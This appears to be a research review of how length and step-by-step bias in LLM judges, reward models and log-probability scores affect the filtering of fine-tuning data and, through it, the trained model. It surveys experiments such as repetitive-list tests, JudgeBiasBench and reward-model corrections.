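# Length and step-by-step bias in language-model scores of training data, and its effect on the trained model

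## How language models grade and select training data

Developers who train a language model on example answers often have another language model grade the examples first, then train only on those with good marks. The grading model may give higher marks to answers that are long or that include every step, for reasons unrelated to their quality. Such answers will then make up a larger share of the selected examples than of the original collection, and the trained model may learn to write the same way. The evidence is much stronger for some parts of this sequence than for others.

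### Supervised fine-tuning and the reasons to filter

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token (a word or a fragment of one) in a very large body of text. The resulting model continues text well but does not reliably answer questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) shows the pretrained version of Llama 3.1 405B completing a phrase about the US president in 2006 with George W. Bush's name, then continuing with the governor of Florida and a deadline in gambling law. The next stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), trains the model on example prompts, each paired with an answer it should reproduce. Lambert describes this stage as teaching the model format and giving it a basis for following instructions.

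For one example with prompt q and answer tokens o₁, o₂ and so on, SFT makes the following sum as small as it can:

−Σₜ log P(oₜ | q, o₁, …, oₜ₋₁)

P is the probability that the model in training gives to the next token of the example answer, given the prompt and the tokens before it. *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (Wang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) writes the full objective as the average of this sum over all the examples. The prompt supplies context but adds no terms to the sum. Each token of the answer adds one term, so a sixty-token answer contributes sixty terms and a two-token answer contributes two. The model also learns to predict any regularity in the form of the answers, such as numbered steps.

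Collections of such examples run to hundreds of thousands or millions, and models wrote many of the answers, with some errors. The usual argument for filtering them, given by Pang, Wei and colleagues (2024) in *Improving Data Efficiency via Curating LLM-Driven Rating Systems*, is that pretraining has already supplied most of the knowledge, so a small, good set of examples may be enough. They trained on 10,000 of 300,000 examples, chosen using corrected model ratings and a measure of diversity, and got better results than with the whole pool. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a technical report for a 7-billion-parameter model, reports a more modest gain. Its developers used a model to grade candidates on several axes, including "step-by-step reasoning coherence", and dropped about half. The average over six benchmarks rose from 67.78 to 68.83. One reasoning benchmark gained 10.10 points, so the other five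 fell slightly on average.

The goal of filtering is less clear than the practice suggests. In *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning*, Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano (2026) criticise the field for invoking "data quality" widely but seldom specifying it. They also warn that a filter can favour some styles of answer over others and undervalue short answers that are correct and useful.

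### One problem, three answers

A small example makes the worry concrete. A school buys 14 boxes of pencils with 12 pencils in each, and hands out 50. How many pencils are left? Here is a terse answer:

> 118.

Here is the same answer as a chain of thought, meaning intermediate reasoning in prose before the result:

> 1. Each box holds 12 pencils, so 14 boxes hold 14 × 12 = 168 pencils.
> 2. The school hands out 50 pencils, which leaves 168 − 50 = 118.
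> 3. The answer is 118.

And here it is as a program of thought, meaning code that gives the answer when a computer runs it:

```python
pencils = 14 * 12
left = pencils - 50
print(left)
```

All three are correct. They are an illustration only, and no measured scores go with them.

### From grading prompt to student model

Suppose a developer's pool of candidate examples includes the pencil problem and its numbered solution. A program pastes both into a grading prompt, a fixed template with instructions for the grader. *AlpaGasus* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses a template in which the grader rates the response from 0 to 5 on one named property, which was accuracy in the main experiments. The grader is instructed to put the number on the first line and an explanation below it. A language model writes from left to right, so the number is fixed before the explanation begins.

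The model that does the grading is an LLM judge (LLM stands for large language model). Its number goes into a selection rule:

S = {x ∈ V : G(x, p) ≥ τ}

The judge G uses a grading prompt p to give each example x in the pool V a score, G(x, p). Each example consists of an instruction, any extra input and a response. The examples that score at least τ (tau) form the set S. Chen and colleagues set this cut-off at 4.5, which kept 9,229 of 52,002 examples. The developer then fine-tunes a model, called the student, on S.

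The judge's scores affect the student only by determining which examples are included in training. An example just above the cut-off counts as much as one with full marks, while an example just below it has no influence. The judge scores each of the three pencil answers separately, so the filter may keep all, some, or none of them. Some developers instead keep the top-scoring share of the pool, so whether an example is kept also depends on how the others score.

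Some cut-offs are much stricter than others. *FineInstructions* (2026) keeps synthetic instruction-answer pairs that score at least 4 out of 5. *DKL* (2026) filters test questions and keeps only pairs that score a perfect 10, which cut one set from 425 to 313.

The wording of the grading prompt also affects scores. In *LegalOne* (2026), a family of models for legal reasoning, the judge scores each example on several dimensions, and the one for reasoning quality includes the completeness of the chain of thought and its "coverage of key inferential steps". A bare "118." contains little that would earn credit on that dimension. A preference for steps may therefore come from the developer's instructions as well as from the judge. Under the rubric in *FineInstructions*, only answers without "extraneous, vague, or repetitive content" can get the top mark, so the numbered solution could be marked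 down for its third line, which only restates the second.

The result also depends on which model is the judge. Pang and colleagues had three models rate the same pool of 300,000 examples from 0 to 5. GPT-4o-mini spread its ratings over the middle of the scale, while Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B rated a large share of the examples 3. The same τ would therefore keep quite different shares of the pool with different judges. Pang and colleagues also show individual mistakes. In one, a model was asked for a sentence about a canoe, a lake and rising, and it wrote a single short line about a girl paddling at sunrise. GPT-4 rated the line 5, but a human rater gave it 3 because it lacked detail.

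### Four kinds of score

A pointwise score is a grade for one answer on its own, as in the pipeline above, while a pairwise judgement is a choice of the better of two answers to the same prompt. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* that the number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of candidates, but that pointwise scores can miss small differences and may shift when the judge model changes. Filters mostly use pointwise scores because a typical pool holds only one answer per prompt.

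Either form can include a reference solution, which helps a lot on mathematics. Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 as a judge on ten maths questions, showing it each pair of answers in both orders. It accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 cases with the default prompt, but in only 3 of 20 when the prompt included a reference solution.

A reward model also outputs a number for how good an answer is, but it is trained specifically to do this on preference data, typically records of which of two answers people liked better. Developers mainly use reward models in reinforcement learning, to reward the outputs of the model being trained, but they also use them to filter data.

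A log-probability score involves no written judgement. It takes the logarithms from the SFT sum above, adds them up and divides by the number of tokens in the answer:

s = (1/T) Σₜ log P(oₜ | q, o₁, …, oₜ₋₁)

T is the answer's length in tokens. A high s means that the scoring model already rates the text as likely, which some developers take as a sign that the example suits the model they want to train.

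This average is inherently biased by length. Wang and colleagues generated 16,000 solutions to 800 maths problems and found that four selection methods of this family all favoured solutions with longer steps. This happens because a step can begin in many ways, so its first token is hard to predict and gets a low probability. The tokens that follow are easier to predict, and a longer step has more of them to raise the average. In one example, an 8-token step starts with a log-probability of −6.69 and averages −2.15, while a 67-token step with the same opening words starts at −5.48 and averages −0.41. Total length had a much weaker effect. Splitting a solution into many short numbered steps should therefore lower its score, because each new step adds another unlikely first token. An LLM judge that favours visible steps would instead score the split version higher.

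Different kinds of score can also disagree when the same model produces both. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, recorded which of two chatbot answers each of four judge models preferred. They then had another model rewrite the losing answer to sound more assertive, more wordy or more flattering, and asked the judges again. The preference flipped in about 35% of cases with pairwise judgements and about 9% with pointwise scores, and the figures for wordiness alone were 35.2% and 9.25%. In a second experiment, where both answers followed the same formatting instructions equally well, pointwise scores tied in 85% to 93% of cases. Pairwise judgements tied in 2% to 7%, although the prompt allowed ties and told the judges to ignore length.

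Tripathi and colleagues interpret this as a sign that pointwise scoring is more robust. Another possible explanation is that a coarse scale hides small preferences, as *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026), a study of judges for spoken answers, suggests. Its judges chose the answer with richer content in 57% to 85% of pairs, yet their pointwise scores were not consistently higher for richer content. One judge gave louder recordings exactly the same average score as the originals but still picked the louder one in 59% of pairs. For a filter, the difference between the two explanations often doesn't matter, because a preference that never changes the score cannot move an example across the cut-off.

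*Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) still finds pairwise judging far more reliable than pointwise rubrics for ranking systems. It also finds that pairwise judges favor the answer in the first position, which gained 8.6 percentage points on average, a bias that pointwise scores cannot have. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that the direction of a length preference can differ by model family, even among judges of the same kind. A bias measured in a pairwise leaderboard judge is therefore weak evidence about the pointwise judge in a data filter, and results for reward models or log-probabilities are weaker evidence still.

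### What counts as bias

A judge is biased with respect to a feature if it gives different scores to two answers to the same prompt that differ in that feature but are equally good on the criterion being judged. Length bias, which many papers call verbosity bias, is a difference in score due to length. Step-by-step bias is a difference in score between two equally correct answers because one shows or elaborates its intermediate steps.

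Whether a score counts as biased depends on which quality is held fixed. The three pencil answers are equally correct, but a pupil who wants to learn the method would get more from the numbered one, and a grader who marks for teaching value would be right to prefer it. If correctness is held fixed, a higher score for the numbered answer counts as step-by-step bias even if the developer's prompt asked for steps. Bias in this sense is an effect on the score and does not imply that anyone made a mistake.

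*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) puts the same idea in causal terms. The effect of a feature on a reward model R is the average of R(X, Y(1)) − R(X, Y(0)), where X is a prompt and Y(1) and Y(0) are versions of a response with and without the feature that are otherwise identical. Such pairs rarely exist, so researchers have a language model write them, but the model also makes changes they didn't ask for. For instance, GPT-4o corrects spelling mistakes while changing something else. *RATE* therefore rewrites each response twice, first to change the feature and then to change it back, and compares the two rewritten versions, so that both have had the same unrequested changes.

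The comparison is easier in mathematics, because a solution can be made longer or shorter and stay correct. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) used a model to pad correct solutions to school arithmetic problems from an average of 171 words to 477. They then compared how often reward models ranked the short and padded versions above a wrong answer. Padding raised the rate for some of the five reward models and lowered it for the others.

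A correlation between length and score does not by itself establish length bias, since a longer answer may deserve its higher score. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026), six model configurations answered 24 exam questions and then graded all the answers against the official scoring standards. For every judge, the median rank correlation between length and score within a question was between +0.60 and +0.74. But the three configurations that wrote answers about 2.3 times as long as the others' averaged 0.868 of full marks, slightly below the 0.875 averaged by the other three. Within a question, the fuller answer covers more of what the examiners asked for and is longer as a result. These judges had a scoring standard, which most data filters lack, so the finding does not rule out length bias in those filters.

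Sometimes the data cannot separate length from quality. In the original comparisons of *JudgmentBench* (2026), the longer output was also the better one by construction in 99.3% of cases. The researchers later generated new outputs to reverse the length order, but they still could not isolate length, because rewriting to a word count may also change the substance. This kind of confounding can inflate estimates of length bias. Across several leading reward models, *RATE* found much larger length effects when it simply compared the average rewards of long and short responses than when it estimated the causal effect.

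Whether the grader scores one form higher when quality is held fixed is a separate empirical question from whether filtering on its scores passes that bias on to the student. If the terse pencil answer and the numbered one both clear the cut-off, the difference in their scores does not change S. If only the numbered one clears it, the training set shifts towards prose steps, and only a training experiment can measure how far the student's own answers shift with it.

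## Do judges give longer answers higher scores?

Many judges favour longer answers even when the extra words add nothing, but some show no such preference. The size of the effect varies a great deal between models, and also depends on the grading prompt and on how close the compared answers are in quality. Most of the evidence comes from pairwise judgements, because they are easy to test. A researcher lengthens one of two answers and checks whether the judge changes its choice.

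### The repetitive-list test

Zheng and colleagues ran an early test of this kind in 2023. They took 23 answers to questions from MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions for testing chatbots. Each answer contained a numbered list. GPT-4 rephrased the list without adding any information, and the researchers put the new version before the original, so a five-item list became a ten-item list that made each point twice. A judge failed if it preferred the padded answer to the original.

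Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each failed on 21 of the 23 answers (91.3%), while GPT-4 failed on two (8.7%). All three judges declared a tie when the two answers were identical, so random guessing does not explain the failures.

With only 23 answers, the failure rates are imprecise, but the difference between 21 failures and two is far too large to be chance. The test is also fairly easy to pass, because repeating a list makes an answer worse and a careful reader would notice the repetition. A judge that passes could still favour padding that is harder to spot.

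### Length and information

A repeated list adds words without information. Longer answers usually contain more information as well, and a judge may be responding to that. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, tried to separate the two. They treat the quality Q of a response z to an instruction x, as a given evaluator sees it, as a function of two components:

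Q(z | x) = f( D(z | x), H(z | x) )

D is desirability, the probability that the evaluator accepts the response. It covers such things as correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic language, and by definition it does not depend on length. H is information mass, the amount of information in the response, which tends to grow with length. Hu and colleagues measure it as a conditional entropy:

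H(Z | X) = H(X, Z) − H(X)

Both entropies on the right are calculated from embeddings, vectors of numbers that represent the texts. Roughly, H(Z | X) is large when the responses vary in ways that the instructions alone don't explain. This is a loose proxy for information, because it doesn't reflect whether the extra content is true or useful.

The experiments use AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions on which a judge compares each tested answer with a reference answer. The win rate is the share of comparisons that the tested answers win. GPT-4 acted as the judge and also wrote the reference answers, so its ordinary answers have a win rate of 50% by construction.

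Hu and colleagues first varied desirability while holding information mass steady. They asked GPT-4 for answers that were biased, inconsistent, illogical, toxic or full of unrelated details, and adjusted the word limits until the entropy matched that of the ordinary answers to within 0.005. All of these answers had win rates well below 50%, while answers it wrote when told to be logical had win rates above 50%. Pasting the same answer three times in a row, which triples the length without adding information, also lowered the win rate. This fits GPT-4's good result on the repetitive lists.

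They then varied the amount of information. GPT-4's concise answers averaged 112 words, its ordinary answers 373 and its detailed answers 488. The concise answers won 16.0% of comparisons and the detailed ones 65.8%. This experiment is harder to interpret than the first, because asking for detail may also make an answer more accurate or relevant.

Hu and colleagues built AdapAlpaca to compare answers of similar length. It has five sets of reference answers, in 200-word bands from 0–200 to 800–1,000 words, and the judge compares each answer with a reference from the same band. (Length-controlled AlpacaEval instead corrects the win rate statistically after the comparison.) With matched lengths, the win rate of the detailed answers fell from 65.8% to 55.4%, and that of the concise answers rose from 16.0% to 28.4%. Much of the advantage of detailed answers therefore depended on their being longer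 than the other answer. But matching the lengths also removes whatever a longer answer gains from saying more, so the fall is not a measure of bias.

Differences in length can also exaggerate how much a model has improved. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method for training a model on pairs of better and worse answers, lengthened the average answer of the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 2 model from 184 to 267 words. Its win rate rose by 8.3 percentage points against the usual references and still rose by 7.0 points against references of matched length.

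### Tests of newer judges

*Judging the Judges* tested five models between April and June 2025. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a short answer to each of 50 questions, then an expanded version with more elaboration but no new facts. The questions covered maths, coding, creative writing, factual knowledge and following instructions. The short answers averaged 64 words and the expanded ones 178. An unbiased judge should call each pair a tie, and the measure of bias is

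b = P(the judge picks the longer answer) − P(the judge picks the shorter answer)

Ties count towards neither probability, so b runs from −1 to +1, and 0 means no overall preference. In a second set of 25 pairs, each pair contained a long answer, averaging 485 words, and a copy cut off after about 40% of the text. In these pairs the longer answer is more complete, so the judge should choose it.

| Judge | b, plain prompt | b, step-by-step prompt | b, step-by-step prompt with rubric | Chose the complete answer over the cut one (plain prompt) |
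|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 | +0.56 | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 | +0.32 | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 | +0.36 | 100% |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.28 | 96% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 | +0.14 | 100% |

Llama's +0.44 means it picked the longer answer 22 more times than the shorter one across the 50 pairs. It could have picked the longer answer 36 times and the shorter one 14 times, or the longer one 22 times with 28 ties. Claude picked the shorter answer six more times than the longer one (−0.12), and GPT-4o two more times (−0.04). A difference of six could easily be chance unless Claude called nearly all the other pairs ties, so the evidence that Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro favour longer answers is much stronger than the evidence that Claude favours shorter ones.

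None of the five judges often chose the cut-off answers, as a judge that simply liked short text would have. Claude and GPT-4o therefore seem to favor complete answers without rewarding elaboration for its own sake, at least with the plain prompt. In 16 of the 50 expanded pairs, however, the "expanded" version was shorter than the original. *Judging the Judges* scores every pair by actual length, which is right for measuring a preference for length, but it means that the longer answer was not always the padded one.

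*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether length can make a judge choose the worse answer. Its benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, starts from pairs in which people had marked one answer as better. Gemini 2.0 Flash shortened the better answer and lengthened the worse one, while keeping the content of each as close to the original as possible. In one example, the better answer says only that 0.9 is greater than 0.11, while the longer one mentions a "detailed examination of the decimal values" and concludes the opposite. A stronger model then removed pairs in which the rewriting had changed which answer was better, leaving 291 length pairs. The benchmark measures the share of a judge's originally correct verdicts that become wrong after the rewriting.

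Among prompted general-purpose models, this share was 11.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 13.0% for Kimi K2, 22.5% for DeepSeek-R1, 30.5% for o4-mini, 41.2% for Qwen3-8B and 66.0% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. It ranged from 23.9% to 73.8% for models fine-tuned as judges, and from 12.5% to 38.2% for seven reward models. A developer who picks a small specialised judge to save money on filtering may therefore get one whose scores are easily skewed by length.

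Accuracy on ordinary pairs does little to protect a judge from length bias. o4-mini was right on 89.0% of the original length pairs and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 88.7%, yet length misled o4-mini almost three times as often. The same is true of reward models. Two built on Llama 3.1 8B had accuracies of 84.5% and 84.2%, but 38.2% of correct verdicts flipped for one and 15.5% for the other.

Some of these flips may have other causes. The rewriting shortened the better answer as well as lengthening the worse one, so a judge could be reacting to something the better answer lost. Two human annotators checked 16 of the length pairs and agreed that the better answer was still better in all of them, which is reassuring, but the sample is small. Judges also sometimes give a different verdict when they repeat the same comparison. *Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested six judges for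 this, and on pairs from human-preference datasets the second verdict matched the first in only 86% to 93% of cases. Those were older models at a fairly random setting, but if Claude 3.7 Sonnet is similarly inconsistent, noise could account for much of its 11.2%, though it could not account for GPT-3.5 Turbo's 66.0%.

Ye and colleagues also tested length directly, on 500 pairs of answers to maths and science questions in which one answer was clearly better. Lengthening an answer left between 88.4% and 97.7% of verdicts unchanged, depending on the judge. The effect grew as the answers got longer, with some judges becoming less favourable to very long answers and others more favourable. In tests of other kinds of bias, judges also changed their verdicts less often on the maths and science pairs than on the preference datasets. Ye and colleagues suggest that bias has little effect on the result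 when one answer is much better than the other. If so, length should matter most when the answers are similar in quality.

The most recent measurement, from August 2026, uses natural differences in length rather than rewritten answers. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026) analysed 12,249 pairs of answers to scientific questions, with preferences from 102 researchers and four open judge models. They used a regression to estimate how much each feature of an answer changes its chance of winning, with the other features held constant. The features included length, the number and variety of citations, and how much of the content was missing from the other answer. Among the researchers, a one-standard-deviation advantage in length lowered the chance of winning by 1.2 percentage points, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. Gemma 3 27B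 and Qwen3 30B strongly favoured longer answers. Skywork-Critic, a model trained to judge, had a negligible length preference.

A regression can control only for measured features. Longer answers often have more headings and lists, and in *Judging the Judges* four of the five judges had a stronger preference for markdown formatting over plain prose than for length. Part of an apparent length effect in natural data may therefore come from formatting.

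All the judges in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, and one model's results don't reliably predict those of later models in the same family. Claude-v1 failed the repetitive-list test almost every time, while later Claude models are among the least affected by length. Nearly all the tests are also pairwise, so they are only weak evidence about the pointwise scores that most data filters use.

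Two other well-known biases, position bias and self-preference, are easier for a developer to avoid. Showing the judge each pair in both orders cancels its preference for the first position. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to score its own writing higher. In Ye and colleagues' experiment, Qwen2 gave its own answers an average of 7.64, while other judges gave them 6.58. Using a different model as the judge removes this bias. Neither remedy works reliably for length, because a long answer is long in either position and the new judge may also give longer answers higher scores.

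### Judges that reason first

Many recent models can write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, and this helps when the longer answer is wrong. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested the small model Qwen3-4B with its "thinking" mode on and off, using pairs with a verifiably better answer. Another model made the worse answer in each pair longer. The judge kept the same verdict an average of 73.9% of the time without thinking and 83.5% with it. The gain was larger on difficult chat questions (59.5% to 71.9%) than on reasoning problems (88.3% to 95.1%). In both modes, length was the most damaging of the six biases tested.

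This result comes from a single small model, and other evidence is more mixed. Zhou and colleagues conclude that reasoning generally makes judges more robust to bias, but their results for length don't fit that conclusion. The reasoning model o4-mini flipped more than twice as often as Kimi K2, which they tested without a reasoning mode. In *Judging the Judges*, asking GPT-4o to analyse the answers step by step moved it from near neutrality to a clear preference for the longer one (+0.26).

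The two kinds of test may require different things of the judge. If the longer answer contains a mistake, reasoning gives the judge a chance to find it. If both answers are correct and contain the same facts, a judge that goes through them point by point may give the longer one credit for elaboration. No experiment has tested this explanation directly, but if it is right, it matters for data filters, because many of the examples they rank are correct.

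### Where the preference comes from

Hu and colleagues trace judges' preference for longer answers to human preference data. Chat models are commonly trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which they learn to write answers that a reward model scores highly. If people tend to choose the more detailed answer, the reward model can learn that length itself is good, and the chat model can learn the same association. A chat model that has learned this preference keeps it when a developer uses it as a judge.

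Several findings support the first steps of this account. Hu and colleagues found that in 14 common preference datasets, the answers people chose were generally longer than the ones they rejected. All ten of the reward models they tested gave GPT-4's detailed answers the highest average score and its concise answers the lowest. Those answers differed in content as well as length, so the scores do not isolate the effect of length. In Fein and colleagues' experiment, padding correct maths solutions raised their scores with some reward models and lowered them with others. Better data may weaken the preference for length. Zhou and colleagues found that 15.5% of correct verdicts flipped for a Skywork reward model trained on a larger and cleaner collection, compared with 22.2% for an earlier Skywork model of the same size. The last step, from reward model to chat model to judge, is plausible but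 has less evidence. Hu and colleagues did not test whether training a model on preferences balanced for length would make it a less biased judge.

The grading prompt can add to the preference, for example by calling for a high level of detail. The rubric in *Judging the Judges* covers accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning, and at least completeness and depth are easier to show in a longer answer. When the prompt combined this rubric with step-by-step analysis, four of the five judges moved towards the longer answer. The rubric's share of that change is hard to estimate, because the step-by-step instruction produced nearly all of it for GPT-4o.

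Telling judges to ignore length may change few of their verdicts. When Hou and colleagues added this instruction to their prompt, at least 97% of each judge's verdicts stayed the same. This makes it less likely that the judges favoured longer answers only because nobody had told them not to.

Longer answers also score higher because they tend to contain more real information. Hu and colleagues found that their measure of information rose steadily with word count, and Hou and colleagues found that all four judges strongly favoured answers with content that the other answer lacked. The researchers in the same study had a much weaker preference for such answers, so a judge that is responding to information could still give it more weight than a human expert would.

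### When longer answers deserve the higher score

Some of the preference for length is justified. A thorough answer can be more useful than a brief one, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge, and human evaluators often agree with the judge. Hu and colleagues had 25 researchers and technology professionals make the same AlpacaEval comparisons as GPT-4. The humans preferred the detailed answers to the references in 61.6% of cases, close to GPT-4's 65.8%. The concise answers won 10.8% of comparisons when humans judged and 16.0% when GPT-4 did, so by this standard GPT-4 was, if anything, slightly lenient on short answers.

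*Judging the Judges* reports a similar result for a prompt that combined a rubric with step-by-step analysis and showed each pair of answers in both orders. The prompt raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with human preferences on MT-Bench from 58.0% to 69.5%, but it also moved the model from a slight preference for shorter answers to a slight preference for longer ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama also agreed with people more often under this prompt and favoured length more. A developer who chooses a grading prompt for its agreement with human raters could strengthen the judge's preference for length without noticing.

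Agreement with human judges is not conclusive, though, because people may also have a length bias. When the references were matched in length, the human win rate for the detailed answers fell from 61.6% to 56.0%. People therefore seem to have given some credit for length too, although the fall was nearly twice as large with GPT-4 as the judge. Whether the longer answers deserved that credit depends on what the extra text contained. In Hou and colleagues' study, researchers judged answers to scientific questions and could look up the cited sources. They gave no credit for length once the regression had accounted for content and citations.

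This defence fails for the repetitive lists, where the extra text adds only repetition, and for JudgeBiasBench, where people had already marked the longer answer as worse. It is more plausible for the expanded answers in *Judging the Judges*. They contain no new facts, but elaboration can make a fact easier to understand, and nobody asked human readers whether those pairs were ties. Some of the +0.44 for Llama may be a reasonable preference for a fuller explanation.

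Whether a longer answer is better depends partly on the question. In one of Hu and colleagues' examples, the instruction was to decide whether a short tweet calling someone an idiot was offensive. GPT-4 preferred an answer of more than 500 words about context, tone and possible harm, while the human evaluators preferred a much shorter reference answer. The long answer may well have contained more information, but the instruction asked for a decision.

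## Do scores favour solutions that spell out their steps?

Scores often favour solutions that spell out their steps, but there are exceptions, including several recent reward models. LLM judges tend to accept an answer more readily when it comes with reasoning, even if the answer is wrong. Log-probability scores favour solutions whose individual steps are long, which can lower the scores of solutions with many steps.

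### Number of steps, step length and total length

A solution with n steps that average ℓ tokens each has a total length of

T = n × ℓ

Changing one of these quantities always changes at least one of the others. Splitting a step in two raises n and lowers ℓ, while T stays about the same. Padding every step raises ℓ and T but not n. Adding a step of average length raises n and T but not ℓ. A rewrite that makes a solution "more detailed" may combine all three changes, so a higher score for the detailed version doesn't show which change caused it.

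*Evaluating and Mitigating LLM-as-a-judge Bias in Communication Systems* (2025) lists preferences for rich content, length and explicit step-by-step reasoning as separate biases. Its definition of the step-by-step bias covers reasoning by the judge as well as reasoning in the answer. Only reasoning in the answer matters here, because a student model would learn from the answer.

### Reward models and detailed solutions

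The most direct test on mathematics is the one by Fein and colleagues mentioned earlier, which lengthened solutions while keeping them correct. They had Llama 3.1 8B attempt each problem in GSM8K, a collection of school word problems, 100 times, and took one correct and one incorrect solution per problem. The same model then rewrote the correct solution to be two to three times longer, with instructions to "detail each step thoroughly" and to add explanation and context.

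In one condition, a reward model scores the short correct solution and an incorrect one of similar length. In the other, it scores the detailed correct solution and the same incorrect one. Accuracy is the share of problems on which the correct solution gets the higher score. The two correct versions are not compared directly, but each is compared with the same incorrect solution, so a reward model that scored detailed solutions higher regardless of correctness would be more accurate in the detailed condition.

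| Reward model | Short correct solution | Detailed correct solution | Short, after correction | Detailed, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 45.8% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 78.9% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 84.5% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 81.9% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 75.3% | 69.8% |

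Of the five models, only DeBERTa, the oldest, did better when the correct solution was the detailed one. It scored 49.5% when the correct solution was the short one, which is no better than guessing, so it could hardly distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones and was mostly choosing the longer text. The four newer models all did worse when the correct solution was the detailed one, and AllenAI-Llama-8B scored 25 points lower. This is strong evidence against a universal step-by-step bias.

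The developers of the newer models trained them on data curated to remove a preference for wordiness. Fein and colleagues suggest that this may have overcorrected and created a bias against wordiness. The rewriting could also be partly responsible. An 8-billion-parameter model wrote the long versions, and a good reward model should give lower scores for any mistakes or rambling the rewriting introduced. The prompt asked for extra context as well as detailed steps, so the fall in accuracy can't be attributed to the steps alone.

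On RewardBench 2, a broad benchmark of prompts and responses, all five reward models tended to give longer responses higher rewards, with rank correlations between 0.27 and 0.61. Yet four of them penalised extra length in a correct maths solution, which the correlations alone would not have shown. Longer responses to general prompts may be better, or the models may treat length differently in maths.

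### A correction inside the reward model

The last two columns of the table show the effect of a correction that needs no retraining. A reward model converts the text into a vector h, and its final layer turns h into a score. Fein and colleagues average h over the detailed correct solutions, subtract the average over the short correct ones, and scale the difference to length 1. The result is a direction p that separates detailed solutions from short ones. They then remove whatever part of h lies along p:

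h′ = h − (pᵀh) p

The final layer computes the score from h′, so the score no longer depends on that direction. The gap between the two conditions narrowed for every model. For AllenAI-Llama-8B, it fell from 25 points to about 6. DeBERTa dropped to near chance in both conditions because its scores had depended mostly on a preference for length, which the correction removed.

The correction assumes that the model represents detail largely along one direction. To check this, the researchers trained a simple classifier to tell detailed solutions from short ones using h, removed the direction it had found, and trained a second classifier. With AllenAI-Llama-8B, the first classifier was almost perfect and the second was almost at chance. The smallest Skywork model still held much of this information after the removal, so removing one direction is not always enough.

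The side effects were small. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3%. When each reward model picked the best of 64 solutions to each of 807 GSM8K problems, the average accuracy of the chosen solutions rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. Almost all the gain came from DeBERTa, which rose from 32.8% to 36.4%, while the others changed by 0.2 points or less. A reward model can therefore have a clear bias on rewritten solutions without choosing much worse among natural ones.

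Fein and colleagues compared their method with an earlier correction that fits one relation between length and reward across all prompts. The earlier method was worse at choosing among the 64 solutions, with an average accuracy of 61.2%, but it nearly eliminated the correlation between length and reward in pooled responses to different prompts, as it was designed to do. Its lower accuracy may matter less for a data filter that applies one cut-off to a pool with a single answer per prompt, because such a filter also compares answers across prompts.

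### Scores for individual steps

A process reward model scores each step of a solution, usually as the probability that the reasoning so far is correct. In *CoLD*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) lengthened individual steps without changing their meaning or correctness, either by duplicating text or by having a model rewrite the steps in more words. The longer versions consistently scored higher. The number of steps stayed the same, so this test comes closer to isolating the effect of step length than the GSM8K rewrites do.

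The correction combines a penalty proportional to length with a second network that estimates how much of the score comes from wordiness. In the test, Llama 3 70B wrote 16 solutions per problem and the process reward model chose one, rating each solution by its lowest-scoring step. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, the correction raised the accuracy of the chosen solutions from 44.8% to 49.2% and cut their average length by 44%. When two weaker models wrote the solutions, accuracy rose by only 0.2 and 1.0 points, though the chosen solutions were again much shorter.

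Rating a solution by its worst step also disadvantages solutions with many steps, since every extra step is another chance of a low score. The same reward model could therefore favour solutions with fewer, longer steps.

*LUCID* (2026) found the opposite tendency in an LLM judge. When GPT-5-mini rated the steps of existing solutions, it under-rated the long steps. The effect was strongest for calculations and weakest for steps that set up the problem or chose a strategy. Length may not be the whole cause, because long steps also tend to come late in a solution, where GPT-5-mini gives harsher ratings anyway. It under-rated restatements in the final fifth of a solution the most, by 43.9 percentage points. The third line of the numbered pencil solution is a step of this kind.

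### What judges praise in their written reasons

LLM judges' written explanations suggest that they favour visible reasoning, although such explanations are weaker evidence than a test that changes the answer in a controlled way. In *Investigating Bias*, Mahran and Simbeck (2025) had three models solve 628 school maths exercises step by step in English, German and Arabic. A panel of LLM judges ranked the three versions of each solution and gave short reasons.

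Across more than 4,000 of these reasons, the judges repeatedly praised clarity, structured reasoning and correct terminology. They often called the English solutions "comprehensive" or "well-structured", and criticised some German ones as "less detailed". Even when all three solutions were correct, the judges preferred those with explicit reasoning that explained why the method worked. One judge marked down a correct German solution because it skipped a step, assuming that the pupil could already rearrange the formula for density.

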